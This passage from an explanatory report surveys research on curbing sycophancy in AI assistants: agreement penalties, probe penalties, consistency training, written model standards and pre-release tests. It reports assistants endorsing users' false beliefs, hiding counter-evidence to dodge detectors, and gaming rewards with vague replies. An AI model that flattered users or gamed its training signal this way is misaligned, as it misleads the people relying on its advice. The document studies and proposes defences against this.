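Here *r* is the original score, and *A* is 1 if the answer endorses the user's belief and 0 if it doesn't. The penalty λ applies only when the belief is false. Shapira and colleagues looked for the smallest penalty that stops training from raising endorsement above the base model's rate. It is

λ = (1/β) × ln(*m*₁ / *m*₀)

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. As before, β is the strength of optimisation, and *m*₁ and *m*₀ are the average weights, e^(β × reward), of endorsing and correcting answers.

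In the earlier example, the base model endorsed a false belief 20% of the time, and endorsements scored 0.405 higher than corrections. At β = 5, an endorsement has e^(5 × 0.405), or about 7.6, times the weight of a correction, and training raises the endorsement rate to 65%. The smallest sufficient penalty is

λ = ln(7.6) / 5 = 0.405

This exactly cancels the endorsements' advantage, so out of 100 answers, 20 endorse the belief and 80 correct it, as they did before training.

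Shapira and colleagues prove that this penalty keeps endorsement from rising while changing the result of ordinary training as little as possible. The assistant can therefore still learn whatever else the raters liked. But the penalty doesn't remove the sycophancy the assistant started with. In this example, a penalty of 0.8 would cut endorsement to about 3%, but it would also move the assistant further from what the raters preferred.

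When answers vary in quality, the penalty needed also depends on how strongly the developer optimises. In the earlier example where a few charming endorsements scored 3, the smallest sufficient penalty is zero at β = 1, 0.53 at β = 2 and 1.00 at β = 3. A penalty set after light training would therefore be too low for stronger training.

Even the right penalty controls only how often the assistant endorses the belief. At β = 3, it would hold that rate at 20%, but nearly all the endorsements would be charming, up from 5% before training. Users might find charming endorsements harder to resist.

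The formula also requires a separate penalty for every prompt, which isn't practical at scale. Shapira and colleagues therefore describe a version with one penalty for all prompts. This version keeps average endorsement from rising, but endorsement can still increase on some questions if it falls on others.

Both versions need an automatic way to recognise false beliefs and endorsements. Suppose a detector misses one false belief in five. If the assistant treats each question separately, endorsement will still reach 65% on the questions the detector misses, and the average will be 29%. Wrongly flagging true beliefs makes the assistant contrarian. If the base model endorses a true belief 80% of the time, and the reward model gives the same score whether or not the assistant endorses it, the same penalty of 0.405 will cut endorsement to 35%.

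Endorsement can also be hard to spot. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, distinguishes phrases such as "you're right that" from a less obvious kind of sycophancy, in which the model supports the user's view and leaves out the evidence against it. A penalty that catches only the phrases could push a model towards leaving out evidence instead. For a business plan, the developer may not know whether the user's belief is false.

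Shapira and colleagues didn't test their penalty on a real model, but Papadatos and Freedman had already tested a similar idea. In *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, they trained a simple classifier (a linear probe) to recognise sycophancy from a reward model's internal activity. They subtracted the probe's score from the reward, then used the result to choose the best of up to 32 candidate comments from an assistant on each of 300 poems that users said they liked or disliked.

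Choosing from more comments made the assistant more sycophantic with the original UltraRM reward model, but less sycophantic with the corrected reward. Papadatos and Freedman warn that probes can be unreliable and that outsiders can't apply the method to companies' private reward models. Their probe also penalised sycophancy in general, so it required no judgement of the poem's quality.

### Training a model to hold its answer

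Consistency training avoids the need to recognise false beliefs. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) asked a model a neutral question and recorded its answer. They then added a remark in which the user favoured a wrong answer, and trained the model to give its original answer. A second version trained the model's internal activity to stay the same when the remark was added.

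The table shows how often two Google models avoided the wrong answer a user suggested to a multiple-choice question. The last row gives the results for direct preference optimisation, which trained the models to prefer their neutral answer to the one they gave after the user's remark.

| | Gemma 3 27B | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 67.8% | 86.0% |
| Consistent answers | 79.5% | 89.2% |
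| Consistent internal activity | 80.1% | 86.7% |
| Direct preference optimisation | 72.5% | 73.0% |

Consistency training helped Gemma much more than Gemini, which was already less sycophantic. It also reduced Gemini's accuracy on neutral questions from 90.3% to 89.1% when the training targeted consistent answers, and to 87.8% when it targeted consistent internal activity. The preference method made Gemini more sycophantic even though every training pair favoured the neutral answer, so developers can't assume that a method that works on one model will work on another.

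This training can't correct an answer that was wrong to begin with, and it could teach a model to ignore a user who has a good point. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) argues that methods of reducing sycophancy should preserve a model's ability to change its answer for good reasons.

Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, tried to teach models to distinguish evidence from pressure. For each of 800 questions, they prepared two sets of evidence that supported opposite answers. The model answered using each set, first without pressure and then after a user had claimed authority and asserted one of the answers. The reward was higher for answers that followed the evidence and stayed close to what the model had said without pressure, and lower for hedging and agreeing with the user's opinion.

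The method reduced sycophancy in five open models, by up to 17 percentage points on a separate test where users suggested wrong answers. But in an early version, the models learned to write short, noncommittal replies. Mohsin and colleagues fixed this by first training the models on answers given without pressure, then limiting how far they could move from those answers.

This reward penalizes agreement even when the evidence supports the user. Only its other parts stop the model from becoming contrarian, so their weight relative to the penalty matters a great deal.

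A third approach works without known correct answers. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) uses the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring rule that pairs each answer with a prediction of how others will answer and rewards answers that are more common than predicted. The paper proves that, under its assumptions, a sycophantic answer receives a lower average reward than an honest one when the group of sampled answers is large. Its experiments suggest that sycophancy falls because rarer answers receive higher rewards. Rare answers can still be false, so the method needs separate checks on accuracy.

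Gemini 2.5 Flash and these open models are well behind today's best assistants. Current models may need less correction, but their sycophancy may also be harder to detect.

### Putting the standard in writing

A developer can also decide in advance how an assistant should treat mistaken users, so that raters' tastes aren't the only standard. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) says an assistant should be willing to disagree respectfully and challenge a user's thinking. By default, the assistant also shouldn't withhold information that would materially change the user's understanding, though explicit instructions can override this default. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) say an update in August 2026 clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises.

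*Claude's Constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) asks Claude to be very helpful while remaining honest and thoughtful, and to avoid sycophancy and deliberately vague answers. The rule against vagueness matters because an evasive reply can leave a mistaken client as confident as agreement would.

In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) measured how well OpenAI's models follow the company's rules. They wrote 596 test prompts covering 225 requirements and had GPT-5 Thinking grade the answers. GPT-4o complied 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89%, and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%.

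These figures cover all the rules, from following instructions to handling sensitive topics, so they aren't sycophancy scores. The test has fewer than three prompts per requirement on average, so it provides little evidence about any single rule. Newer models also differ from GPT-4o in many other ways, and Guo and Wolfe note that the rules had changed since the older models' training. To show that a written rule changes behaviour, a developer would have to train two otherwise identical models, one with the rule and one without it.

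There is better evidence that instructions given during use can change behaviour. Naveed and Fain's objective version of GPT-5.4-mini differed from the ordinary one only in its instructions, and it kept correct answers much more often. But in the SWAY experiments, simply telling a model not to be sycophantic sometimes backfired.

Willison (2026) quotes an Anthropic study that used an automatic classifier to look for sycophancy in real conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance. The classifier checked whether Claude pushed back, held its position when challenged, gave praise in proportion to merit and spoke frankly. It found sycophancy in 9% of conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Claude may be more sycophantic when users care more about the answer, or the classifier may be less reliable on questions with no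 agreed answer.

### Testing before release

A written rule can stop a bad release only if someone checks whether the model follows it. OpenAI had no such check for sycophancy before its April 2025 update to GPT-4o. It has since promised not to release a model that fails such a check, however popular the model is.

A release test needs to be large to detect small changes. Suppose the old model endorses false beliefs in 10% of test conversations and the new one in 12%. A developer would need about 3,800 conversations with each model for an 80% chance of detecting the increase, or somewhat fewer if both models answered the same prompts. With 600 each, the rate would have to rise by about five percentage points for the same chance of detection.

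The test should also include users who are right, so that a model that always disagrees can't pass it, and it should be realistic enough that the model doesn't recognise it as a test.

Arenas could help by publishing, beside each model's ranking, a score for its accuracy when users argue for a wrong answer. An ordinary accuracy score wouldn't be enough, because Naveed and Fain's four versions did about equally well until a simulated user argued this way.

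Showing both numbers would let a hospital or a school choose a less popular model for a good reason, though it wouldn't change what voters like. Developers might train their models to do well on the published questions, so the arena would have to keep replacing those questions.

The remedies address different failures, so a developer or client may need several. Two of the remedies in the table, hiring rules and scored track records, come from outside AI.

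| Remedy | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|
| Rating advice after real or simulated outcomes | People rate advice before they know how it turned out |
| Independent raters | Askers prefer answers that share their mistakes |
| Rebalanced preference data | A reward model learns from justified agreement to reward all agreement |
| Agreement penalty | Optimisation amplifies a small reward for endorsing false beliefs |
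| Consistency training | A model abandons a correct answer after hearing the user's opinion |
| Written standard | Approval is the only measure of good advice |
| Release test that can block a launch | A company releases a more sycophantic model because users like it |
| Accuracy under pressure shown beside arena rankings | Votes hide how easily a model abandons correct answers |
| Hiring rules | Advisors lose business by reporting unwelcome facts |
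| Scored track records | Clients mistake confidence for accuracy |
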